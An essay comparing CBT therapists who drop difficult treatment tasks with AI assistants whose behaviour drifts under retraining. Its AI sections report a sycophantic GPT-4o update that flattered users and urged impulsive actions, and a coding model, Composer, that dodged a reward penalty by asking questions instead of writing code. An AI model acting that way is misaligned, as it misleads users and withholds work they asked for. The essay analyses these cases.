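# Drift in continually updated AI assistants, compared with therapists who depart from protocol

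## What drift means for a therapist and for an AI assistant

In psychotherapy, drift is the tendency of trained clinicians to stop delivering parts of a treatment that has worked in trials. In AI assistants such as ChatGPT, it is an unwanted change in behaviour that appears as the developer retrains the system. In both fields, practice moves away from written guidance that is still in force.

Therapists and assistants also both deal with people whose immediate reactions can be a poor guide to what will help them. A patient feels relief when a frightening exercise ends early, and a user may enjoy praise for a weak business plan. The therapist sees the relief and may end the next exercise early too. A developer who trains on users' approval can make the next version more likely to give such praise. But a therapist can examine their own motives, whereas an assistant changes because of what engineers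 do, so the comparison needs checking case by case.

### Therapist drift

The psychologist Glenn Waller described the clinical problem in *Evidence-based treatment and therapist drift* (2009), a paper on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). CBT is a structured treatment that changes beliefs and behaviour through set tasks, many of which the patient does between sessions. Waller observed that drift usually runs from "doing therapies" to "talking therapies", as therapists keep holding sessions but drop the tasks. This is a large loss in CBT because the therapist coaches the patient for only one of the 168 hours in a week, and the patient is supposed to use the other 167 to put the coaching into practice.

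A later review, Waller and Turner's *Therapist drift redux* (2016), returns to that arithmetic and gives the definition most useful here. It defines therapist drift as clinicians' failure to deliver a treatment they have learned to deliver, or to deliver it adequately, "even where resources exist to allow us to do so". This excludes therapists who weren't taught properly and clinics that allow too few sessions for the treatment to work. Better courses would help those therapists and more money would help those clinics, but neither is an obvious remedy for drift, because a drifting therapist already has the training and the time. The definition applies whether a therapist drops a task knowingly or without noticing, and the patient gets the same diluted treatment either way.

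Drift can be hard to tell apart from a lack of training in practice. *Clinicians' Experiences of Delivering Cognitive Behaviour Therapy Ten (CBT‐T)* found that therapists using a ten-session form of CBT did not always keep to the guidelines, and linked this to therapist drift. However, the researchers did not ask why, and the same therapists reported needing more support with two of the techniques, so some of the apparent drift may have been a lack of training.

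### A shortened exposure exercise

A protocol sets out in writing the steps of a tested treatment and their order. Suppose a man avoids lifts because he is certain he would collapse in one. His therapist uses exposure, the part of CBT in which patients deliberately face what they fear. Under the protocol, the man should write down what he expects to happen, ride the lift for twenty minutes without any calming technique, and then compare his prediction with what happened. But after six minutes he is shaking and asks to get out, so the therapist opens the doors and teaches him slow breathing on the landing.

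When a therapist stops an exposure exercise early, both therapist and patient feel better at once, but the exercise no longer serves its purpose. Becker-Haimes, Klein and colleagues (2022) explain in *Clinician Maladaptive Anxious Avoidance in the Context of Implementation of Evidence-Based Interventions* that exposure provokes distress on purpose, so that the patient can learn that the feared thing does not happen or is easier to bear than he thought. The exercise can succeed even if his anxiety does not fall during the session. Stopping early can also strengthen the belief "I cannot handle this" and the habit of escape, according to *When Attempts to Help Backfire*, a review of treatments for anxious young people. The review bases that warning on theory and clinical anecdote. Studies of exposure have not reported such harm, though researchers may not have looked hard for it.

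Researchers who study drift measure fidelity, which combines adherence and competence. Adherence is how far a therapist does what the protocol prescribes, and competence is how skilfully the therapist does it. In the lift example, adherence is low because the therapist cut the ride short and added a technique that the protocol rules out. A colleague might show high adherence but low competence by keeping the patient in the lift for all twenty minutes but explaining the task so badly that he spends them with his eyes shut, counting seconds.

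Fairburn and Cooper (2011), in *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training*, compare therapy to surgery, where adherence would be choosing the right operation and competence would be performing it well. They would drop the distinction in everyday practice, since "doing the right things badly" helps a patient no more than doing the wrong things well. The distinction is still useful for studying drift, because a supervisor who judged only the skill of the therapist on the landing would find nothing wrong if she had given an excellent breathing lesson, as she may have.

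Whether she has drifted depends on more than what she did in the lift. If she knows exposure only from a lecture, she lacks training, and if her clinic needs the room back after ten minutes, she lacks resources. She may also have a good reason to stop. Becker-Haimes and colleagues describe a patient who has just learned of a death in the family, and they consider a therapist's reluctance to continue in that case sound judgement. They criticise only therapists who ease or abandon an exercise mainly to calm their own nerves.

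### How a developer updates an assistant

An AI assistant starts as a base model, a large neural network trained to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as able to play many characters. In post-training, developers use examples and then rewards to teach it to play one character, the assistant.

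OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates to one model, GPT-4o, in about a year, each involving new post-training. The developers first train the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers to a prompt, the developers' system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI uses several kinds of score, called reward signals, at once. These cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's written rules, and whether users like it.

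The weights on these signals matter as much as the signals themselves. In the simplest arrangement, the developer multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Suppose a user with a poor business plan could get either a candid answer, which scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, or a flattering one, which scores 0.7 and 0.8. If accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.80 to 0.72. If both weights are 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery in similar conversations, even though nobody asked for that and both scores may be correct.

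The result is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is untrue or against their interests. OpenAI found that the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering them.

Before each release, OpenAI runs the candidate model through sets of test questions and safety checks, and experienced staff spend time talking to it. OpenAI then runs a small A/B test, giving some users the new version and others the old, and compares their reactions. Developers often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one update, so the updated model can behave in ways that none of the separate tests revealed.

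User feedback, meaning what users' reactions reveal about an answer, can enter this cycle in several places. A thumbs-up can change the model directly if it is used as a reward signal. In an A/B test, it doesn't change the model but can determine whether the public gets it. Complaints after release can lead the company to withdraw an update or alter the next one. Feedback can also change the written rules that set the standard for the model's behaviour. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that OpenAI has made many changes to its rules in response to public comment.

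### Periodic and continuous retraining

*Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that deployed systems should keep learning for as long as they receive a usable reward. It reports that most makers of language models instead train on fixed datasets and release new models every few months. Its leading example is Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its maker, Cursor, completes a round of release and data collection in one and a half to two hours. After this kind of training, the tool made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

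Cursor has extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects users' reactions to the current version, turns them into reward signals, adjusts the model, tests it for signs of deterioration and releases the result. The cycle is short because reactions to an old version are a less reliable guide to improving a new one, and training on them raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

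Composer also provides a small, clear example of drift. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by not writing code. Over successive rounds it became more likely to answer a risky request with a clarifying question. Such questions are often welcome, but nothing in the reward kept them from becoming too frequent, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. Cursor's engineers saw the fall in their monitoring and changed the reward. Composer's behavior closely resembled that of a therapist who keeps talking and puts off the hard exercise, although the cause was a flaw in a scoring rule rather than anxiety.

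Jackson and colleagues see real users as a safeguard, because users have work to finish and are harder to satisfy than a simulated test. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. This is plausible for code, because users soon notice when a program fails. The argument is weaker for advice, because a person who enjoyed a flattering answer may never find out that it was bad, and their thumbs-up stays in the data.

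### Four things that go by the name of drift

For an assistant, the counterpart of a protocol is a behaviour specification, the maker's written statement of how the assistant should act. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. A model can depart from it without having drifted, because OpenAI usually writes the document for a point up to three months ahead. The model may not have had the relevant training yet, much like a therapist who has not yet been trained in a protocol. The closest parallel to therapist drift in OpenAI's account is a case it lists separately, in which training "can inadvertently teach" behaviour contrary to the document. OpenAI treats this as a serious bug.

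Behaviour drift is a change in how an assistant acts, across updates, that its maker did not intend. It is called value drift when it affects which aim the assistant favours when aims conflict, such as being candid and pleasing the user. Either kind can build up slowly over many updates, as Composer's habit of asking questions did, or arrive at once in a regression, which is the loss of a wanted behaviour caused by a particular update. After a regression, the maker can normally restore a sound earlier version, but after a slow change it may be unclear which version was the last good one.

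An assistant can also change within one long conversation while the model stays the same. Lu and colleagues found that this often happens with emotionally vulnerable users or when the conversation turns to how the model works. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) found that three models leveled off at a stable distance from their goals and that reminders generally reduced the drift. However, *ContextEcho* (2026), which tested 23 leading models in long coding sessions, found that the size and onset of drift varied widely.

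Finally, a maker may change the standard on purpose. A model that changes to match a new rule has not drifted, and neither has a therapist who follows a new edition of the manual. OpenAI published the Model Spec in May 2024 and had revised it twice by April 2025, according to *SpecEval* (2025). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announce a further revision on 18 August 2026, whose changes included clarifying how assistants should handle false premises and removing advice meant for older models.

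Revising the rules makes drift harder to measure. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) put 596 test prompts to successive OpenAI models and had another model grade the answers against the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them and the later GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. Guo and Wolfe believe that most models really did improve, but they also expected some rise because the older models were graded against a version of the Model Spec written after their training.

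Slow change across updates and sudden regression are the two kinds of AI drift comparable to therapist drift, because in both the assistant's behaviour departs from a standard that has not changed.

### Questions to ask of each case

Four questions make the clinical and the AI cases comparable.

- What was the standard? For a therapist it is normally the protocol. For an assistant it is the behaviour specification or, where the maker has published none, whatever else shows what the maker intended.
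- What pulled behaviour away from it? Habit, anxiety and the client in the room all act on a therapist. On an assistant the pull comes through training, above all through what the reward signals favour and how heavily each one counts.
- How did anyone notice? Supervisors can score recordings of therapy sessions, but Fairburn and Cooper point out that they usually score few, that the therapist often picks them, and that the scorer often knows the therapist. Patients' results are an indirect measure. Most of the difference in death rates between heart surgeons, for instance, comes from how many high-risk patients each one takes. Users' ratings of an assistant have a similar weakness, since they record whether people liked an answer and not whether it served them.
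- What corrected it? A therapist may return to the protocol through supervision or further training. A developer can restore an earlier version, change the reward, or add an anchor, which is anything fixed that holds behaviour near a standard while training goes on, such as a penalty for moving too far from an earlier model.

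## Therapists who leave out the difficult parts of treatment

CBT for an eating disorder asks patients to do several things they would rather not do: keep a food diary, return to regular meals, try foods that frighten them and be weighed in front of the therapist, normally once a week. Suppose a woman with bulimia, an illness of bingeing and then trying to undo the binge, is certain that three ordinary lunches will make her gain three kilos. She may still believe this after a month of discussion, but weighing her can show within seconds that it is wrong. CBT for anxiety disorders relies on exposure for the same reason. The manuals describe these tasks plainly, yet Waller and Turner conclude from the research on drift that the behavioural methods are the ones therapists tend not to use.

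### How often the tasks go missing

Two surveys, one of therapists and one of patients, asked about much the same tasks. *To Deliver or Not to Deliver Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Eating Disorders* (Mulkens, de Vos and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 139 Dutch clinicians who said they used CBT for eating disorders. *Are we really delivering evidence-based treatments for eating disorders?* (Cowdrey and Waller, 2015) surveyed 157 people, all but one of them women, whose therapists had told them their treatment was CBT.

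| Task | Clinicians who use it with more than 90% of patients (Mulkens and colleagues) | Patients who recall it (Cowdrey and Waller) |
|---|---|---|
| Regular eating | 62% | 82% |
| Food diary | 43% | 53% |
| Exposure | 41% | 60% |
| Routine weighing | 29% | 39% |
| Homework of any kind | not asked | 88% |

Weighing patients comes last in both columns, although the columns measure different things, so the gap between them means little. About a third of the Dutch clinicians weighed hardly any of their patients. Only 14 of the clinicians used food diaries, regular eating, exposure and work on beliefs all with nearly every patient, and that count does not include weighing.

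Most patients did get homework, which doesn't quite fit the description of therapists who only talk in Waller's *Evidence-based treatment and therapist drift*. But barely half remembered keeping a food diary, which is a form of homework, so many therapists must have been setting something else. Seventy per cent of patients said they spent most sessions on whatever was on their mind. When Cowdrey and Waller sorted the accounts by pattern, 18% resembled the treatment in the manuals. The largest group, 48%, had received what the researchers labelled "CBT-Lite", with plenty of thought records but little weighing or food monitoring. The therapists were not short of time, since patients with bulimia had an average of 45 sessions and the recommended number is 20.

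These patients came from support organisations, so the sample probably missed people who had recovered and moved on, and some patients were recalling treatment from years earlier. But therapists have given similar accounts. In Alberta, von Ranson, Wallace and Stevenson interviewed 118 clinicians who had treated eating disorders and found that even those who called themselves CBT therapists used CBT's specific techniques infrequently.

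Becker-Haimes and colleagues estimate that fewer than a third of clinicians routinely use exposure with suitable anxiety patients. *Support on four paws*, a 2025 plan for a trial of therapy dogs, cites German data in which therapists used exposure in fewer than half of behavioural treatments for anxiety disorders and under 30% of those for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Therapists who do use exposure often choose a milder form. In *Examining Community Clinicians Use of Imaginal Exposure with Childhood Anxiety Disorders* (2023), more than half of the therapists often or always had children imagine the feared thing instead of facing it, and only 15% often or always left the office to do exposure.

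Some therapists leave out the difficult parts of treatment because they lack training, which is not drift. Speers, Bhullar and colleagues (2022), in *Correlates of Therapist Drift in Psychological Practice*, reviewed 66 studies and found that even therapists who regularly see patients suited to exposure ask for more training in it. The review also describes a clearer case of drift, from a study of panic disorder. Among therapists who already used interoceptive exposure, in which patients deliberately bring on the bodily sensations of panic, 41% also taught controlled breathing, although no evidence shows that it adds anything and some patients may come to use it as an escape.

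The 13 British clinicians in *Clinicians' Experiences of Delivering Cognitive Behaviour Therapy Ten (CBT‐T)* knew when they were leaving the ten-session protocol. They added sessions or addressed problems other than the eating disorder, and one described a "session zero" to get to know the patient. They also found it hard to end treatment on schedule with people who had not managed to change, and one spoke of having to tell a patient "you've not done enough to receive any more of our help".

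### The accommodation loop

Waller and Turner explain much of this with a loop they call accommodation. Suppose the woman with bulimia arrives after a bad week, dreading the scales. Her distress makes the therapist anxious, perhaps about her crying or not coming back. The therapist postpones the weighing, and they spend the hour talking about how she has been feeling. Both of them relax, but her belief about the lunches goes untested for another week, and the therapist has in effect agreed that the scales were too much for her. She is anxious again at the next session, and the therapist is more likely to skip the weighing because skipping it brought relief last time.

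Relief turns this into a habit, just as it sustains a phobia. An action that quickly ends something unpleasant is more likely to be repeated, which psychologists call negative reinforcement. Postponing the scales brings relief within seconds, while the harm to the patient appears weeks or months later and has other possible explanations. Waller and Turner cite several studies in which therapists attributed their departures from protocol more to the patient's poor motivation or severe symptoms, or to practical obstacles, than to themselves. The therapist also never learns whether the patient would have coped.

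Eventually the therapist may stop suggesting the task. Waller and Turner expect this to happen soonest in therapists who find uncertainty hard to bear. The sessions may then be calm for both people. The therapist no longer suggests the task and then gives way, which an attentive therapist might have noticed.

The loop is a model, and the evidence for it comes from studies of its parts. Speers and colleagues describe a study in which therapists with more negative beliefs about exposure chose less frightening tasks, tried more often to calm the patient, and more readily agreed when the patient asked for less. In a German study of OCD, therapists who feared side effects were less likely to use exposure, and the effect was stronger when patients had reacted to the idea with fear or resentment. The last step, in which the disorder persists, assumes that the omitted task would have helped. The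 evidence on that is more mixed. *Therapist Drift from CBT is Associated with Substance Use Among IPV Offenders* (2026) reports a link between drift and substance use, but not between drift and violence towards partners.

### Fear for oneself and fear for the patient

CBT requires both therapist and patient to try things without knowing how they will turn out, so therapists who hate uncertainty should find it especially hard. Mulkens and colleagues tested this with a questionnaire, part of which measures how far uncertainty stops a person from acting. Clinicians who scored higher on that part tended to make less use of exposure (r = −0.38) and behavioural experiments (r = −0.33), which are planned tests of a patient's belief. The first correlation corresponds to about a seventh of the variation between clinicians in their use of exposure. The correlations for weighing and food diaries were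 close to zero. Intolerance of uncertainty may therefore help explain why some therapists leave out exposure, but it does little to explain why they leave out weighing.

Daglish and Waller (2019), in *Clinician and patient characteristics and cognitions that influence weighing practice*, gave 74 clinicians descriptions of patients who differed in diagnosis and distress, and asked about weighing them. According to Speers and colleagues, this study also found no link between a therapist's anxiety and open weighing, in which the patient sees the number. Beliefs mattered more, and Daglish (2018), a thesis on the same subject, reports that clinicians followed the weighing guidelines less if they thought badly of open weighing or readily treated a patient as an exception. The strength of that link appeared to depend on the patient's diagnosis and how much her weight distressed her.

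Therapists who avoid exposure may fear mainly for the patient. In one survey in the review by Speers and colleagues, therapists commonly agreed that exposure could overwhelm or re-traumatise patients, but they did not strongly endorse their own distress as a reason for avoiding it. Another found no association between therapists' anxiety and their willingness to use exposure, though those who thought it riskier than other therapies used it less. Some therapists in *Patient and Therapist Perspectives on Treatment for Adults with PTSD* (2021) acknowledged avoiding treatment because they feared making symptoms worse. In 1973 the psychologist Paul Meehl called this attitude the "spun-glass theory of the mind", meaning the fear that a fragile patient will break if asked to change. Waller and Turner point out that such a patient may spend the rest of her week in extreme distress anyway.

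What would help depends on why a therapist avoids exposure. One who overestimates the danger might change her mind on learning that serious harm from exposure is very rare, as *Exposure to exposure* (2023) reports, while one who can't bear to watch a patient shake probably needs practice more than facts. Surveys are a poor way to tell the two apart, because therapists are more comfortable saying they are protecting a patient than saying they are protecting themselves.

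These surveys are also weak evidence about cause. Mulkens and colleagues asked clinicians about their temperament, beliefs and practice at a single point in time. Fear of using exposure may lead therapists to avoid it, but avoiding it may also sustain the fear, because a therapist who never uses exposure gets no chance to see it go well. The study also relied on clinicians' own reports of what they did in sessions. Clinicians chose whether to answer, and nobody knows how many ignored the invitation. Speers and colleagues found similar weaknesses in many of the studies they reviewed, including untested questionnaires and samples that may not have been representative.

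Farrell, Deacon and colleagues (2013), in an experiment that Waller and Turner describe, varied what clinicians learned about exposure therapy. Those who learned more about its negative consequences tended to make the therapy less demanding and to calm the patient inappropriately. Beliefs about danger can therefore lead therapists to ease the treatment, whatever their temperament. A training course that dwells on the risks of exposure might have the same effect, even if its teachers don't intend it.

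### Manuals, self-confidence and experience

Many therapists also dislike the treatment manuals that set the standard. Speers and colleagues cite an American survey from 2000 in which 38% of psychologists had little or no idea what a treatment manual was, and 7% used one often or almost exclusively. In a British survey from 2013, 16% had little or no idea and 51% used one often or almost exclusively, though the difference may be due to the country rather than the year. In another study, 55% of participants said they did not use manuals for eating disorders because they found them too constraining. The word "manual" seems to cause some of the dislike, since therapists in one study expressed no negative attitude to evidence-based practice until the questions mentioned manuals.

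Yet using a manual does not guarantee that clinicians will deliver the whole treatment. In the Netherlands, 83% of clinicians said they used one. They ran more behavioural experiments than the others, but were no more likely to weigh patients, ask for food diaries or use exposure. The British clinicians who delivered the ten-session treatment mostly liked having a protocol, and one called it "containing", but they still departed from it.

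A therapist who thinks she is doing well has little reason to check. Waller and Turner cite Walfish and colleagues (2012) and Parker and Waller (2015), who found that the great majority of therapists rate their skills well above average and very few place themselves in the lower half. The Dutch clinicians were more modest, rating themselves 63 on average on a scale where 50 meant as good as their colleagues, with nobody below 45. Those ratings may be partly accurate, since clinicians who volunteer for a survey about CBT could well be better at it than those who don't. Clinicians who rated themselves higher used regular eating more than others did and the remaining tasks about as much, so overconfidence seems less a cause of drift than a reason therapists fail to notice it.

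Experience does not reliably correct the problem either. Speers and colleagues found 24 studies of how therapists' experience relates to their use of tested treatments or their attitudes to them. Overall, more experienced therapists used these treatments less and were more sceptical of them, although nine studies found no relationship and two tentatively suggested the opposite. Waller and Turner also cite work from 1982 that gives some evidence that therapists become less effective in the years after they qualify. In the patients' survey, 37% of those who thought their therapist was in their twenties described something close to full CBT, compared with about 14% of those with older therapists.

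Most of these studies compare different therapists at one time rather than following the same people through their careers. A therapist who learned another method decades ago and kept to it would therefore look the same in the data as one who learned CBT and drifted from it. The pattern is also hard to explain if anxiety is the main cause. The British clinicians said that their anxiety about the ten-session treatment fell as they gained experience, so if anxiety were the only cause, experienced therapists should drift least. Habit and confidence in their own judgement may matter more as anxiety falls. Another study in the review found that more experienced therapists were more confident in their skills and more inclined to see therapy as an art than a science.

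### Faith in the relationship

Many therapists consider the therapeutic alliance, the working relationship between therapist and patient, a main source of change, so they can justify putting off anything that might strain it. In the Dutch survey, clinicians who rated the alliance as more important made less use of weighing, food diaries and regular eating. They were also willing to continue treatment for longer when patients refused to be weighed, a correlation of 0.37 that was among the largest in the survey.

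Two meta-analyses put the correlation between the alliance and the outcome of therapy at 0.22 and 0.26. Squaring these correlations shows that alliance and outcome share about 5 to 7% of their variation (Waller and Turner give 5 to 6%), which is less than many therapists assume. Technique doesn't necessarily account for the rest, because patients also differ in how ill they are and in what happens to them outside therapy. The figure may even understate the importance of the alliance. If nearly all the therapists in these studies got on tolerably well with their patients, the studies could reveal little about what happens when the relationship fails.

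The correlation does not show which comes first. A good relationship might help patients improve, or patients who are improving might warm to their therapist. Researchers can test this by measuring symptoms and the alliance repeatedly during treatment, and Waller and Turner cite several such studies in which early improvement in symptoms led to a better alliance. Mulkens and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis that found the same sequence in adults receiving CBT for eating disorders. If that is right, a therapist who postpones the scales to protect the relationship gives up something that would have strengthened it. Others in the field, however, maintain that patients need a good alliance before they can change.

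The manual for the ten-session treatment tells therapists to press for change from the first session and not to set time aside for building the alliance. Clinicians who used it still described strong relationships with their patients, and some were surprised by this. One said that the alliance grows stronger when patients make the changes. The clinicians were volunteers who mostly liked the treatment, and one of the researchers was the lead author of its manual, but in earlier interviews patients also rated the alliance highly.

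### How hard patients push

Therapists often say they leave out difficult parts of treatment because of the patient, and there is some support for this. *Weighing patients within cognitive-behavioural therapy for eating disorders* (Waller and Mountford, 2015) describes reluctance about weighing among patients as well as therapists, and the German OCD study suggests that a patient's fear or resentment makes exposure less likely.

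Waller and Turner reply that patients appear to view exposure more favourably than their therapists do. The two studies they cite are weaker support than the claim suggests. One surveyed psychologists, and the other concerned the treatment preferences of people in law enforcement, whom Cowdrey and Waller describe as potential patients. People may approve of exposure on a questionnaire and still want to escape once it starts, for example by begging to get out of a lift after six minutes. In that case, the therapist should settle the terms beforehand and expect the patient to protest.

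Much of the omission happens before the patient has had a chance to object. Therapists are less likely to offer a tested treatment to someone with several disorders, which Waller and Turner say the available evidence does not justify. The clinicians in Daglish and Waller's study had only a written description to go on, with no patient present. Some of the pressure therapists feel comes from their own prediction of how a patient will react, and a therapist who leaves something out because of that prediction never finds out whether it was right.

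### Supervisors who stop challenging

Supervision is the usual safeguard, and limited research suggests that it helps therapists keep their skills, as coaching after a training course can. But Waller and Turner describe "supervisory drift", in which a supervisor, also wanting to protect a relationship, challenges the therapist less and less. They cite studies in which supervisors rated therapists' abilities more highly than independent judges or even the therapists themselves did. A therapist who suspects she has been too soft may therefore hear from her supervisor that she is doing fine.

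The shift from doing to talking can also happen in supervision. Speers and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which supervisors often described techniques instead of demonstrating them, partly because they lacked confidence in using them. Seventeen of the Dutch clinicians supervised others, and their answers did not differ from the other clinicians' in any clear pattern. Supervisors' attitudes seem to influence the people they supervise. In a study of a psychological treatment for cancer patients, a supervisor's attitude to the treatment predicted whether therapists took it up and were still using it a year later.

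### CBT for the therapist

Waller and Turner doubt that policy or guidelines can do much about what happens in the consulting room. They suggest that therapists treat their own avoidance as they would a patient's. A therapist would start by reading the manual she owns and learning the evidence on the tasks she dislikes. She would watch for slips between supervision sessions, and if the protocol called for exposure this week and none took place, she would ask herself why straight away. She would also test her own beliefs with behavioural experiments. If she expects a patient to think less of her after a firm push, she can write down that prediction, push, and see what happens to the relationship. Finally, she would do exposure herself, in role play or with patients, without the soothing remarks she normally uses to calm them both. Supervisors could do the same with their fear of upsetting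 a supervisee.

Becker-Haimes and colleagues cite two studies in which training that addressed clinicians' anxiety about exposure led to better use of exposure than ordinary training did. *Exposure to exposure* sets out a plan for applying the principles of exposure to therapists while they train, but has no results yet. Waller and Turner themselves say that researchers still need to test the effect of such proposals.

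One weakness of self-monitoring is that it depends on the judgement of the person who may be drifting. Waller and Turner say that therapists and supervisors probably cannot be relied on to judge their own work or each other's. They would therefore also track each therapist's results over time, and check adherence when the results get worse. Comparing a therapist with her own past record avoids some of the unfairness of comparing her with a colleague who sees easier patients, though her caseload may change too. She also has to use the information. In *The impact of measurement based care at scale* (2025), a programme to get clinicians to use patients' questionnaires raised the share of sessions in which they discussed the answers from 52% before it began to 62% after it ended. The share was slightly higher while the programme was running.

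Speers and colleagues are wary of more surveillance. Checking adherence throughout a career would be expensive, and they think it might teach therapists to perform the approved behaviour only when someone is watching. They also think it is too early to select trainees by personality, an option Waller and Turner raise. The evidence is thin. Both reviews cite the same 2013 study of therapists' openness to experience, but Waller and Turner report that open therapists followed the protocol more closely, while Speers and colleagues report that they followed it less closely. Speers and colleagues would rather improve supervision and continue training throughout a career. They concede that most continuing-education courses are loosely regulated, and that therapists tend to add what they learn to their existing methods without giving any up.

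## Counsellors whose skills fade after a training workshop

Addiction counsellors usually keep up their training through one- or two-day workshops, and many have learned motivational interviewing (MI) this way. MI is a counselling style for people who are unsure about changing. A man may know that drinking is wrecking his marriage but be unable to picture an evening without it. An MI counsellor asks him open questions, reflects back what he says and leaves the decision to him, so that he voices his own reasons for drinking less. Warning him or arguing with him goes against the method. Hall, Staiger and colleagues (2015), in *After 30 Years of Dissemination, Have We Achieved Sustained Practice Change*, suggest that avoiding this may be the hard part, because counsellors have to suppress old habits such as giving advice and confronting clients.

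*A Randomized Trial of Methods to Help Clinicians Learn Motivational Interviewing* (Miller, Yahne and colleagues, 2004) describes a pilot study from 2001 in which 22 probation counsellors took a two-day workshop on motivational interviewing (MI). Afterwards they made 47% more of the responses that MI calls for, but they showed no clear drop in the responses it rules out, and their clients reacted to them much as before. The counsellors nevertheless left the workshop believing they had learned MI, and they were less interested in further training.

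### A trial of five kinds of training

For the main trial, Miller and colleagues recruited 140 licensed clinicians who treated addiction and wanted to learn MI, and randomly assigned them to five groups. Every group received a manual and training videos. One group of 24 took a two-day workshop and got no further help for eight months. Three other groups also took the workshop. Of these, 33 clinicians received written feedback on recordings of their sessions, 34 could have up to six half-hour coaching calls, and 26 had both. The remaining 23 clinicians studied on their own and took the workshop only after the four-month check.

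Clinicians sent in a recorded session with a real client before training and again at 4, 8 and 12 months. They also interviewed an actor playing a client on the morning after the workshop. Coders rated from 1 to 7 how well each session followed the overall spirit of motivational interviewing. The researchers set the threshold for proficiency at 5, as a large clinical trial had done.

| Training | Before | Just after workshop | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
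|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop alone | 3.29 | 4.57 | 4.14 | 4.58 | 4.40 |
| Workshop and feedback | 3.82 | 5.00 | 5.13 | 5.13 | 5.33 |
| Workshop and coaching | 3.79 | 4.76 | 5.04 | 5.00 | 5.24 |
| Workshop, feedback and coaching | 3.65 | 5.04 | 5.44 | 5.00 | 4.88 |
| Self-study, then workshop after month 4 | 3.65 | 4.91 | 4.13 | 4.18 | 5.15 |

At four months, the clinicians who had only taken the workshop scored 4.14, almost the same as those who had not yet taken it. But the workshop-only group had started lowest and kept about two-thirds of its gain, so Miller and colleagues overstate the loss on this rating when they call it a return to baseline. The other three workshop groups improved over the same months. All four groups had moved from an actor to real clients, so harder conversations alone can't explain why only one group's score fell.

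The statistical support is modest because only 14 people in the workshop-only group sent a usable recording at four months. The four workshop groups differed reliably on the overall rating, but not when the researchers tested all six measures together. The self-study group's scores also make it less clear that feedback helps. After its late workshop, this group received feedback on its recordings but no coaching, and its score fell from 4.91 to 4.18 by month eight, the steepest fall in the table, then rose to 5.15 once coaching began. After month eight, the researchers gave each group the feedback or coaching it had missed, so the last column does not compare the original forms of training.

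By then many clinicians had stopped sending recordings. The researchers had usable ones from 76% of participants at four months, 54% at eight and 45% at twelve, when only eight people remained in the group with both kinds of support. Those who dropped out had scored about the same as those who stayed, both before and just after training. But those scores can't show how the dropouts were doing later, and counsellors who had given up on MI would have had a reason not to send a recording.

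The clinicians in this trial were also keen learners. Those in the coaching groups completed an average of five of their six calls. By contrast, in the pilot study, where a supervisor had arranged the training, the researchers offered up to six free follow-up sessions and the median number attended was zero. In *The dissemination of motivational interviewing in Swedish county councils*, Beckman, Forsberg and colleagues (2017) had so much trouble recruiting 174 practitioners for a similar trial that they suspected those who joined were highly motivated.

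### How much follow-up it takes

Schwalbe, Oh and Zweben (2014), in *Sustaining motivational interviewing*, pooled 21 training studies covering 987 providers. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers expressed every change in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Workshops raised skills by 0.76 standard deviations, which would put an average trainee above about 78% of the group as it was before training. When nothing followed the workshop, skills fell by 0.30 standard deviations over the next six months, a loss of roughly two-fifths of the gain. When feedback or coaching followed, skills barely changed (0.03 standard deviations).

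On average, three or four follow-up sessions over six months were enough to keep skills steady. Skills improved a little (0.19) in groups with five or more hours of follow-up and declined very slightly (−0.06) in groups with less. These hours are partly estimated, because Schwalbe and colleagues assumed an hour per session when a study gave no length. Changing the workshop itself, for example by splitting it into shorter parts, did not clearly help, and skills still fell by 0.27 in groups that had such workshops but no follow-up.

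The estimate for workshops alone at six months comes from only four groups. Most of the evidence also compares one study with another, so the groups that got coaching may have differed in other ways. Groups that missed less of their follow-up gained 0.12 over six months, while groups that missed more lost 0.10. Coaching may have caused this difference, or the people who kept attending may have been those who would have kept practising anyway. Too few studies went on long enough to show what happens after coaching stops.

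Miller and colleagues nevertheless write that proficiency was "generally well maintained" in their trial, which is one of the 21 in the meta-analysis. The two findings are compatible. Miller and colleagues judged all the groups together, and 69 of the 83 workshop-trained clinicians who sent a recording at four months had received feedback, coaching or both. They also compared the later scores with those from before training, whereas Schwalbe and colleagues measured the change from just after the workshop, so a group that lost a good part of what it learned could still score better than it did before training.

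Retaining a skill helps little if the skill level is low. Hall and colleagues found that only two of the 11 studies with usable figures had at least 75% of clinicians meeting the beginner's standard at follow-up, and both continued monitoring and training. One of the two, *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills* (Forsberg, Forsberg and colleagues, 2010), followed only three counsellors on a Swedish stop-smoking line, whose average skill improved over two and a half years of supervision. But most caseworkers in *Fidelity of a Motivational Interviewing Intervention for Improving Return to Work* fell short of good competence, despite supervision throughout the trial and six days of training.

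One way to ration support is to wait until a counsellor shows signs of needing it. *Testing a Motivational Interviewing Implementation Intervention in Adolescent HIV Clinics* describes a planned trial in which every provider gets two coaching sessions in the first three months and a skills test every quarter after that. More coaching is required for anyone who scores below an intermediate level and optional for the others.

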